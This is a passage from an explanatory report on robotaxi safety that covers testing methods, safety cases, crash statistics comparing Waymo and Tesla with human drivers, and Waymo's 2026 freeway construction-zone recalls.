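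Engineers can also run the new release silently while a human drives. The software receives live sensor data and works out what it would do, but doesn't control the car. This can reveal, for example, that the new planner would have braked for a row of bins that it mistook for a lane closure. A company with many cars can collect many cases where the software and the driver disagree, without letting untested software drive. But a disagreement doesn't show which of them was right. Although silent running covers roads that the company has not yet recorded, it shares the main weakness of log replay, which is that the software never has to deal with the results of its own choices.

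Before removing the operator, the company needs to have investigated every serious intervention and driven enough miles for the absence of further ones to be meaningful evidence of safety. Rarer failures take more miles to detect.

### A test manager's lawsuit against Tesla

A lawsuit that became public in July 2026 alleges problems with the supervision of road testing. Javier Medrano managed Tesla's FSD test fleet in Houston before the company launched its robotaxi service there. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, he alleges that Tesla raised the number of vehicles and operators he managed from 15 to 38, across three shifts a day. Tesla's baseline was one manager for every 15 operators, and other test cities had several safety leads.

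Medrano's duties included checking footage, riding along with operators and investigating incidents. Reviewing even one hour of footage a week for each of 38 operators would fill a normal working week. He says he asked for more staff in February 2025 and for time off in March.

At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, one of the test vehicles hit a member of the public. Medrano says he took the operator's emergency call while asleep, gave her unsafe advice and later had no memory of it. She stayed at the scene for an hour, and Campbell reports that an allegedly impaired person approached her there. Medrano says a human resources representative told him to put his phone on "Do Not Disturb". Tesla fired him on 1 May.

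Press accounts differ on who worked the longest hours. Electrek reports that the test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week, while Richman (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, reports that Medrano himself worked up to 80. The difference matters for safety because a tired test driver may fail to prevent a crash, whereas a tired manager may mishandle one that has already happened.

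Tesla did not respond to requests for comment and, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, had not publicly addressed the allegations. The only replies on record are those Medrano attributes to his superiors. He says Tesla's Autopilot director, Pete Scheutzow, told him "I don't get the impression you're drowning" and later blamed him for not delegating.

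These are one side's claims. Medrano is representing himself, works for a rival electric-car company, and wants his job back and compensation. After firing him, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two team leads from Dallas, which fits his complaint that the job was too big for one person. None of the press accounts establishes whether the software caused the collision or whether the operator could have prevented it.

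The Next Web also reports that the operators belonged to a "Rodeo Team", whose members deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and intervened at the last moment to produce training data. Some of the Chinese safety operators whom Chu and colleagues interviewed were similarly told to hold back. Waiting leaves the operator less time to prevent a crash, and the people nearby have not agreed to the experiment.

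### Driverless trips and the first passengers

Companies often let their own staff ride without an operator before they admit the public. These trips test the tasks that the operator used to handle, such as pulling over for an ambulance, coping with a door left open, or getting an answer from remote assistance. Because no operator is there to take over, the company should already have strong evidence that the car can do without one. Staff are more helpful than typical passengers, however, because they know how the car works, report problems, and are unlikely to fall asleep drunk.

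The company then opens the service to a limited number of people in a limited area. In California it also needs the state's permission. A Waymo filing to the state's utilities regulator distinguishes the operational design domain for driverless testing from the one for deployment. The state's motor vehicle agency approved a new deployment domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025. A small launch exposes fewer people to any fault, but rare faults take longer to appear. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes continued monitoring to check that the cars still meet the targets on which the company based its approval.

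A company that updates its software every few weeks can't repeat months of road testing each time, so later releases depend more heavily on replay and simulation. Waymo's August 2025 release reached its fleet with the school-bus fault in it. Either Waymo's tests did not include a long enough wait behind a stopped school bus, or the company did not treat the result as a failure.

### Safety cases and the standards behind them

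Before a launch, somebody has to decide whether the company's results from many different tests are good enough when taken together. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria for this decision and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as a judgement about the risk that remains in a new deployment. All nine authors worked at Waymo, so the paper is a company's account of how it assesses itself.

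UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives long lists of topics that the case must cover and calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the taxi detects cones at night". Evidence consists of facts people can check, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A test report alone is not a safety case, because it leaves out the argument.

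Under ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers set safety requirements for the learned component, show that their training and test data are good and complete enough, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable for the vehicle as a whole. For the lane-closure release, the engineers might require the network to detect 99.9 percent of cones from 60 metres away, and then show that their data includes dirty, toppled and half-hidden cones. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees had difficulty turning broad goals into requirements for a network. This process addresses that difficulty, though someone still has to choose and justify the 99.9 percent figure.

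Waymo published its approach in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Waymo's summary of the work (2023) describes architectural, behavioural and in-service operational hazards. A badly placed sensor would be an architectural hazard, and a reckless merge would be a behavioural one. The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power outage was an operational hazard, and tests of the driving software alone would probably not have revealed it.

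Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases fit AI poorly because such cases assume that engineers specify what a system does before they build it, while developers discover many of a trained model's abilities afterwards. They focus mainly on general-purpose AI, and some of their objections apply less to cars. For instance, they worry that outside suppliers may change a model without notice, but a robotaxi company that trains its own network decides when to update it. The company still discovers many of the network's abilities only after training, so its safety case for the lane-closure release has to rest mostly on tests.

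### A safety case for closed lanes

Suppose the company wants to claim that "the car stays out of closed lanes". The claim needs tightening first. A police officer may direct the taxi into a closed lane, and no test can prove that the car will never make a mistake. A better version would be that the taxi enters a closed lane without instructions at no more than one closure in 10,000. The case might then rest on four narrower claims:

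| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the kinds of closure that the taxi will meet | City permits, recorded drives, the list of hazards | Crews improvise, and emergency closures have no permits |
| The taxi recognises those closures in time | Log replay and track tests | The recordings may come from only a few cities |
| Once it recognises a closure, it stays out, even when avoiding something else | Closed-loop simulation and tests of the runtime check | Simulated drivers may make room more readily than real ones |
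| Updates preserve these abilities | Repeated tests on every release | A new prediction may trigger an old rule in a new way |

If all four claims hold, the taxi should stay out of closed lanes at the promised rate. The first claim is the weakest because the evidence for it comes from closures the company already knows about. Further tests of familiar closures strengthen the second and third claims but add almost no support for the first.

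Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 98 percent of the closures that the taxi meets are of kinds the company has tested, and it wrongly enters one in 10,000 of those. The other 2 percent are of untested kinds, and it wrongly enters one in 10:

failure rate = 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000098 + 0.002 ≈ 0.0021

That is about 21 failures in 10,000 closures, and roughly 95 percent of them involve the untested kinds. A fleet that encountered 40 closures a week, as Aurora's trucks did in Texas, would make about four mistakes a year. Perfect performance on familiar closures would prevent only about one mistake every five years. The company would do far better to look for unfamiliar closures, or to make the taxi stop and request help when the road ahead doesn't resemble anything it has encountered.

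Waymo's July 2026 recall over freeway construction zones left it unclear whether the second claim, the third or both had failed. Anyone writing a safety case that separates the two claims would have to find out.

### Cars that take instructions

Some experimental driving systems use the same kind of vision-language-action model as many newer robots and accept instructions in ordinary words. A passenger might tell such a car to overtake, turn or reverse. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that this creates a new hazard, because a car could obey an instruction to reverse without checking whether someone is behind it.

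Their method, RAISE, starts from a standard hazard analysis. For each function of the car, the analysts ask what would happen if it failed in a given situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Yu and colleagues used nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. A normal hazard analysis considers only what goes wrong, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is reasonable. They then wrote two reusable argument templates, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones.

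The test needs both safe and dangerous instructions, because only a car that weighs the instruction against the scene can do well on both. A car that obeyed everything would do perfectly on the safe instructions, and a car that ignored its passenger would reject every dangerous one, much as some of the robot arms in earlier experiments kept reaching for the same object whatever anyone told them.

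Yu and colleagues tried the method on SimLingo, a driving model that uses only a camera and runs in the CARLA simulator. They state these conditions in their safety case, and its top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only within them. The work shows how to organise such an argument but provides no evidence about a real car on a real street, where the earlier doubts about simulation would also apply.

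Instructions also multiply the number of tests. "Pull in on the right" is harmless on an open street but dangerous when a crew is working in the right-hand lane, so engineers can't label an instruction safe or unsafe without knowing the scene. Combining 50 instructions with the 1,800 lane-closure scenarios would give 90,000 tests, and rephrasing the instructions would add more. Yu and colleagues plan to extend their templates to ambiguous and deliberately misleading wording.

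## What can miles driven prove?

A safety case rests mostly on situations that engineers thought to test. Once a fleet carries passengers, its crash record adds evidence from situations that nobody chose. How much that record proves depends on how far the cars have driven and how rare the event being measured is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without killing anyone. Its true death rate, r per mile, could still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of getting through n miles is:

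(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that still fits the record, statisticians look for the r that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

They can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the latest year they used:

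n = 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than average US traffic. After 200 million such miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3 ÷ 200 million, or 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the US average of 1.09, so the fleet could still be deadlier than human drivers. If there is one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles.

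Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions. To measure a death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to cause about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Proving a 20 percent improvement takes even longer. More common events need far fewer miles:

| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
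| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers also changes. In 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so about 173 million miles without a death would have been enough.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now has thousands of cars and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But at its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take more than 50 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

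Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately on its safety page. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence about its cars' safety comes mainly from crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags.

### Being in a crash and causing one

Most comparisons count every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it, so they include a crash where a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light. This avoids arguments about fault and also captures cases where a robotaxi braked for no good reason and the driver behind hit it.

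Human crash rates have to count the vehicles involved in crashes, as robotaxi rates do. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each was in a crash after 100. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A researcher who compared a robotaxi fleet's crashes with the first figure would overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

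To find out who caused the crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports that companies had sent to NHTSA for *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They found 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024 that seemed serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. The Waymo car was the main contributor in five of these and possibly in another five. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, a Waymo car hit the vehicle in front twice, and another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind 13 times.

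Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the same pattern across all the companies that report driverless crashes. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so among human drivers the ratio of striking to struck is 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

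This ratio could make a car that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because being hit more often lowers the ratio. Jang looked for signs of this and found none. Driverless cars were stationary in 52 percent of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars.

Jang also found reason to distrust the companies' written accounts of crashes. Records of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the written accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven of them. Jang therefore based the ratio on the contact records. Teoh and colleagues had to judge responsibility from the written accounts, so the Waymo cars may have contributed to more than 10 of the 64 crashes.

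### Waymo's record against human drivers

The main peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crashes appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo researchers, compared 11 types of crash with police records from the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo reported that its cars also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

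Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below come from its published figures, and some are calculated from the percentages. The intervals are based on the assumption that crashes are independent, and they account only for chance.

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
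|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity and marks cases without a report as unknown, so the number could rise. But even six crashes would be a reduction of about 90 percent.

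The improvement is largest where a careful driver can do most to prevent a crash, for example by not running a red light. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. A car can do little about a distracted driver behind it, and the reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48 percent, with 88 instead of 169.

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while people often don't tell the police about a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent.

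Some cities had far too little data. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

### Objections to the comparison

**The average driver may be too easy to beat.** Streetsblog (2026) made this criticism when it reported on the IIHS study. The human figures include drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a driverless fleet "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. It would like to compare them with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

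According to a figure Kalra and Paddock cite, 41 percent of fatal crashes involve alcohol. As a rough calculation, if excluding every impaired or distracted driver halved the human crash rate, Waymo would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer serious ones than the remaining drivers.

Newer cars are also a harder benchmark than older ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Professional drivers would be another useful comparison. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars with human Uber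 drivers in San Francisco, but had only about a million driverless Waymo miles to work with at the time.

**Waymo's cars drive on different roads.** They travel on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo excludes freeways from both its own crash rate and the human one. It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for people, so the lack of this adjustment may well make Waymo look worse in the comparison.

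The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's figure falls to 4.56, which is still more than three times the IIHS figure. Removing the adjustment makes the two benchmarks nearly equal in Phoenix (1.33 and 1.33) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73).

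The difference is probably geographic. Waymo's benchmark reflects the dense streets of San Francisco, while the IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark seems to better match where its cars drive. If Waymo used the IIHS benchmark with the same allowance for unreported crashes, its reduction in San Francisco would be 64 percent instead of 90.

**Driverless crashes cause fewer injuries partly because many of the cars are empty.** About half the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44 percent, so empty seats account for about 42 percent of the gap. They have much less effect on the airbag comparison, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone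 is in the car. Airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes, and Waymo did not adjust the airbag figure for unreported human crashes. The airbag comparison is probably the fairest of the three main ones.

**Waymo supplies much of the evidence.** Its employees wrote most of the studies, and all the mileage figures come from the company. Waymo points to peer review and publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The IIHS study is the best independent check, although it too depends on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage reports to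 be mandatory for every company.

The size of the reduction is debatable, especially in San Francisco, but none of these objections comes close to explaining all of it. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers by every reasonable benchmark.

### Tesla's published figures

Tesla got its "ten times safer" figure by comparing its own airbag crashes with a federal count of tow-away crashes, many of which were milder. The federal data had a separate category for airbag crashes, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office.

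Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides. Teslas using the company's assistance systems then travelled about three times as far between crashes as other vehicles, not ten. The size of the error follows from these two results:

| | Airbag crashes | Tow-away crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using driver assistance | 1 | not used |
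| All US vehicles, same distance | 3 | 10 |

Tesla's method can't be right, because it would make an average car, with three airbag crashes over this distance, appear 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 times safer than average.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that the software is three times safer than a person. Electrek (2026) reported that the Teslas were 4.1 years old on average, while the US fleet averaged 12.8. Newer cars of every make have features that prevent crashes. Phil Koopman told Reuters that the comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a "World War II bomber". The Teslas also had drivers supervising the software.

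Tesla used similar numbers to seek approval in Europe. In a presentation to Swedish regulators, it said that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). Tesla also said FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate assumed Teslas would replace every US vehicle, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

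The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, said it relied on its own tests, not marketing claims. It did not say whether it had assessed the US statistics. Reuters later reported that European regulators were keeping the safety data on FSD secret. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions.

FSD may still make driving safer. Tesla has the data to test this, for example by comparing crashes with and without FSD in cars of the same model and age on the same roads. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university to verify.

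### What a good average can hide

Waymo's record shows how often its cars have crashed so far. People who worry about learned components want to know whether the next update, city or unusual event will make the cars do something nobody expected. The record is weaker evidence about that, for three reasons.

First, the rule of three assumes that the same system drove all the miles, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, said in the American Statistical Association's *Exploring the Impact of Statistics in Automated Driving Systems* that every new version "essentially puts a new system on open road".

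Suppose Waymo drives 24 million miles with a release over six weeks and has no serious-injury crashes. The upper limit on the release's rate of such crashes is then 3 ÷ 24 million, or 0.125 per million miles, which is below the human benchmark of 0.21. But the absence of crashes is a poor test of whether the release is worse than the one before. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect about 0.27 serious-injury crashes in six weeks. A release five times as dangerous would average 1.3, and would still have about a one-in-four chance of causing none.

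Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool data from different versions of a technology, and that recent miles make up most of its total. It also reported the same reduction in injury crashes, 82 percent, at about 170 million miles and at 271 million. The two totals overlap, but Waymo would be unlikely to get these results if its updates often made its cars much more dangerous. The record is evidence that its process for approving updates has usually worked, though it doesn't show that any particular update was safe.

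Second, the roads change. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to launch. None of the five cities in its record gets much snow, but Waymo is preparing to carry passengers in Denver, and it plans to expand to London and Munich. An overall average would be slow to reveal a problem in a new place. Suppose the cars drive 1 percent of their miles on a new type of road, where they have 20 times their usual rate of injury crashes:

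overall rate = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 times the usual rate

The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 79 percent, a change that chance could explain. Yet on the new roads, the cars would be 3.6 times as dangerous as human drivers, assuming people crash there as often as elsewhere. Waymo publishes results for each city, which makes such a problem easier to find, but a new city starts with few miles. The long tail also makes problems harder to find, because new kinds of situations keep turning up even after tens of millions of miles.

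Third, every car in the fleet can have the same fault. One person's bad habit affects one car, but the update behind Waymo's school-bus recall reached more than 3,000. Guo worries that a software bug or malicious attack could affect millions of vehicles overnight. The usual confidence intervals don't account for shared faults, because they treat crashes as independent.

For faults that arrive with an update, the number of updates matters more than the number of miles. Suppose a company has installed 200 updates and none has caused a disaster. By the rule of three, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent per update. That figure is the same whether the fleet drove 20 million miles or 2 billion. The true risk may be far lower, but engineers have to establish that from their tests and the way they install updates, not from mileage.

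### The case for judging by total harm

Some people think these worries get too much attention. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues that people compare machines with an idealised version of their own driving, and that the resulting delay leads to deaths. Slotkin points to San Francisco's power outage, when Waymo's stalled cars made the news although none of them crashed and nobody was hurt. By comparison, about 115 people die on an average day in crashes with human drivers in the United States, and few of those deaths get national attention.

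Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, made a similar point about the IIHS study. He told Smart Cities Dive that these cars should be judged by data from "millions of miles", not by a single viral video. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

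Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how many crashes a pause in service could cause. Its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 42 fewer crashes a year. If Waymo stopped all its cars for three months to look for a suspected fault, and human drivers covered the same miles, there would be roughly 11 more serious-injury crashes. The pause would prevent more of these crashes than it caused only if the fault was likely to cause more than 11.

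By the same figures, shared faults would have to cause an average of 42 serious crashes a year to cancel the benefit. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would have to involve about 4,200 serious crashes, or nearly one for every car in the fleet. A smaller disaster would be terrible, but it would not make the fleet more dangerous than human drivers in the long run.

This calculation assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, and the cars drive empty between trips. Teoh and colleagues point out that the extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to reverse it. This understates Waymo's case, because at its current injury rate, each mile of human driving would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi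 miles before injury crashes increased.

Total harm includes the harm from a fault shared by the whole fleet, so anyone who judges by total harm has to estimate it. The disagreement is over how much weight to give a disaster that hasn't happened. Nidhi Kalra told the American Statistical Association that perfectly rational people would put the cars on the road "as soon as we can start saving lives on average", but that people don't work that way. There is also a practical reason to give disasters extra weight. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash helped end Uber's programme, and another did the same at Cruise. If a disaster took a safer fleet off the road, the lives it would have gone on to save would also be lost.

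The argument against delay applies only to fleets with a record like Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because neither company had published enough information about its mileage. Without those figures, nobody outside a company can tell whether delaying its cars would increase or reduce deaths.

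## How are surprises caught and corrected after launch?

A good mileage record can't rule out trouble from the next update or unusual road, so a robotaxi company has to keep watching its cars after launch and correct whatever its tests missed. Waymo's failures at freeway construction zones in 2026 are an unusually well-documented example. The company noticed the problem, took its cars off the freeways, installed a fix and sent them back, but a few months later they were driving into closed lanes again.

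### From an odd drive to a software update

Companies learn about odd behaviour from passengers, police, other drivers and the cars' own recordings. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, far more than its staff could watch, so software has to choose which drives people review. It might pick out every drive with hard braking, a near miss or a request to remote assistance. Waymo told NHTSA that it found its first known school-bus violation through "field monitoring".

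Automatic review can miss errors of recognition. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, its log shows a car driving steadily along an open lane. To find the error, the company needs information that the car didn't use, such as a list of planned closures, a call from the highway police, or a larger, slower model that reprocesses the camera images. Suppose the review catches 30 percent of wrong entries into closed lanes. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of missing six in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. But if the review relies on the same perception software as the car, it may miss all six for the same reason the car did.

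At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews serious cases and can restrict where the cars drive. A Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall. A restriction is usually the quickest response, because the company can, for example, stop sending cars onto freeways before anyone knows what went wrong. Engineers then look for the cause, change the software and test the new version, including on recordings of the failures.

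The company can install the new version on a few cars first. Suppose it has a new fault that appears once in 100,000 miles, and 5 percent of a fleet the size of Waymo's receives it. Those cars drive 200,000 miles in a week, so the fault appears twice on average:

chance of at least one appearance in a week = 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86 percent

If the whole fleet had received the update, the fault would have appeared about 40 times. But a fault that appears once in 4 million miles would take 20 weeks on average to appear in the small group, and the company would probably have replaced the version by then. Faults that depend on an unusual road closure are likely to be this rare.

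In the United States, a safety defect also requires a recall filing. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can update them remotely, so the filing mainly puts the problem on the public record.

### Asking a person for help

While engineers work on a lasting fix, remote assistance can help individual cars. If a car's software can't determine which side of a row of cones is open, it can send a question to a remote agent, who looks at the car's camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes.

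Remote assistance works better on city streets than on freeways. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it has to choose a lane before a remote agent answers or slow down in fast traffic. Mistaking a closed lane for an open one also wouldn't trigger a request for help. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone failures included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had already entered a zone, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Waymo did not specify what new capabilities the agents had.

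Many cars can also need help at once, as they did during the San Francisco power outage, and a smaller event can cause this too. Ten agents who each take 30 seconds per request could easily serve 1,000 cars that each request help once every two hours. But if a closure on a busy route makes 200 of those cars request help within the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes.

A company can reduce the load by reusing answers. Once an agent has confirmed that a ramp is closed, the company can mark it closed on every car's map so the other cars don't need to ask. But a wrong answer then spreads too. By contrast, when an agent wrongly told a car in Austin that it was not waiting for a loading school bus, the error misled only that car.

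### Thirteen wrong entries in spring 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do so |
| 20 April | The Field Safety Committee starts a series of meetings and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
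| 8 June | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 12 June | Waymo files the recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the remedy |
| 25 June | Waymo starts returning cars to freeways |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, first in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
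| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo announces a pause in its other freeway markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs. These were planned construction zones, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car arrived. The committee kept its restrictions in place until the company had improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures and response to them.

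The committee first met a day after the five entries of 19 April, but nine days after the first entry. Waymo's staff may have been studying that first case in the meantime, but a single odd drive can look like bad luck in a way that five in a day can't.

In the Bay Area failures, by contrast, the cars drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and continued at speed through the roadworks. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that a passenger's video showed a car speeding through cones and past police. None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

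The remedy addressed both possible causes in Waymo's filing, misplaced priorities and failure to recognise the construction zone. It gave construction zones higher priority, improved recognition of them, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better.

Waymo deployed the remedy quickly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still listed the remedy as under development, but Waymo later reported that installation had begun on 16 June. The first cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the last ones received the update on 29 June. Presumably only updated cars returned before then.

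The public had to wait another month, until 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo has not explained the gap, but it may have used the time to drive without paying passengers. When it brought the rides back, Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that they would cover its entire service area, "including areas with construction".

### The autumn failures and their dates

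The second recall covers closed freeway lanes in general. Rivers reports that Waymo listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November, before the last three incidents, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

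California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its ban on two incidents. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past two highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it.

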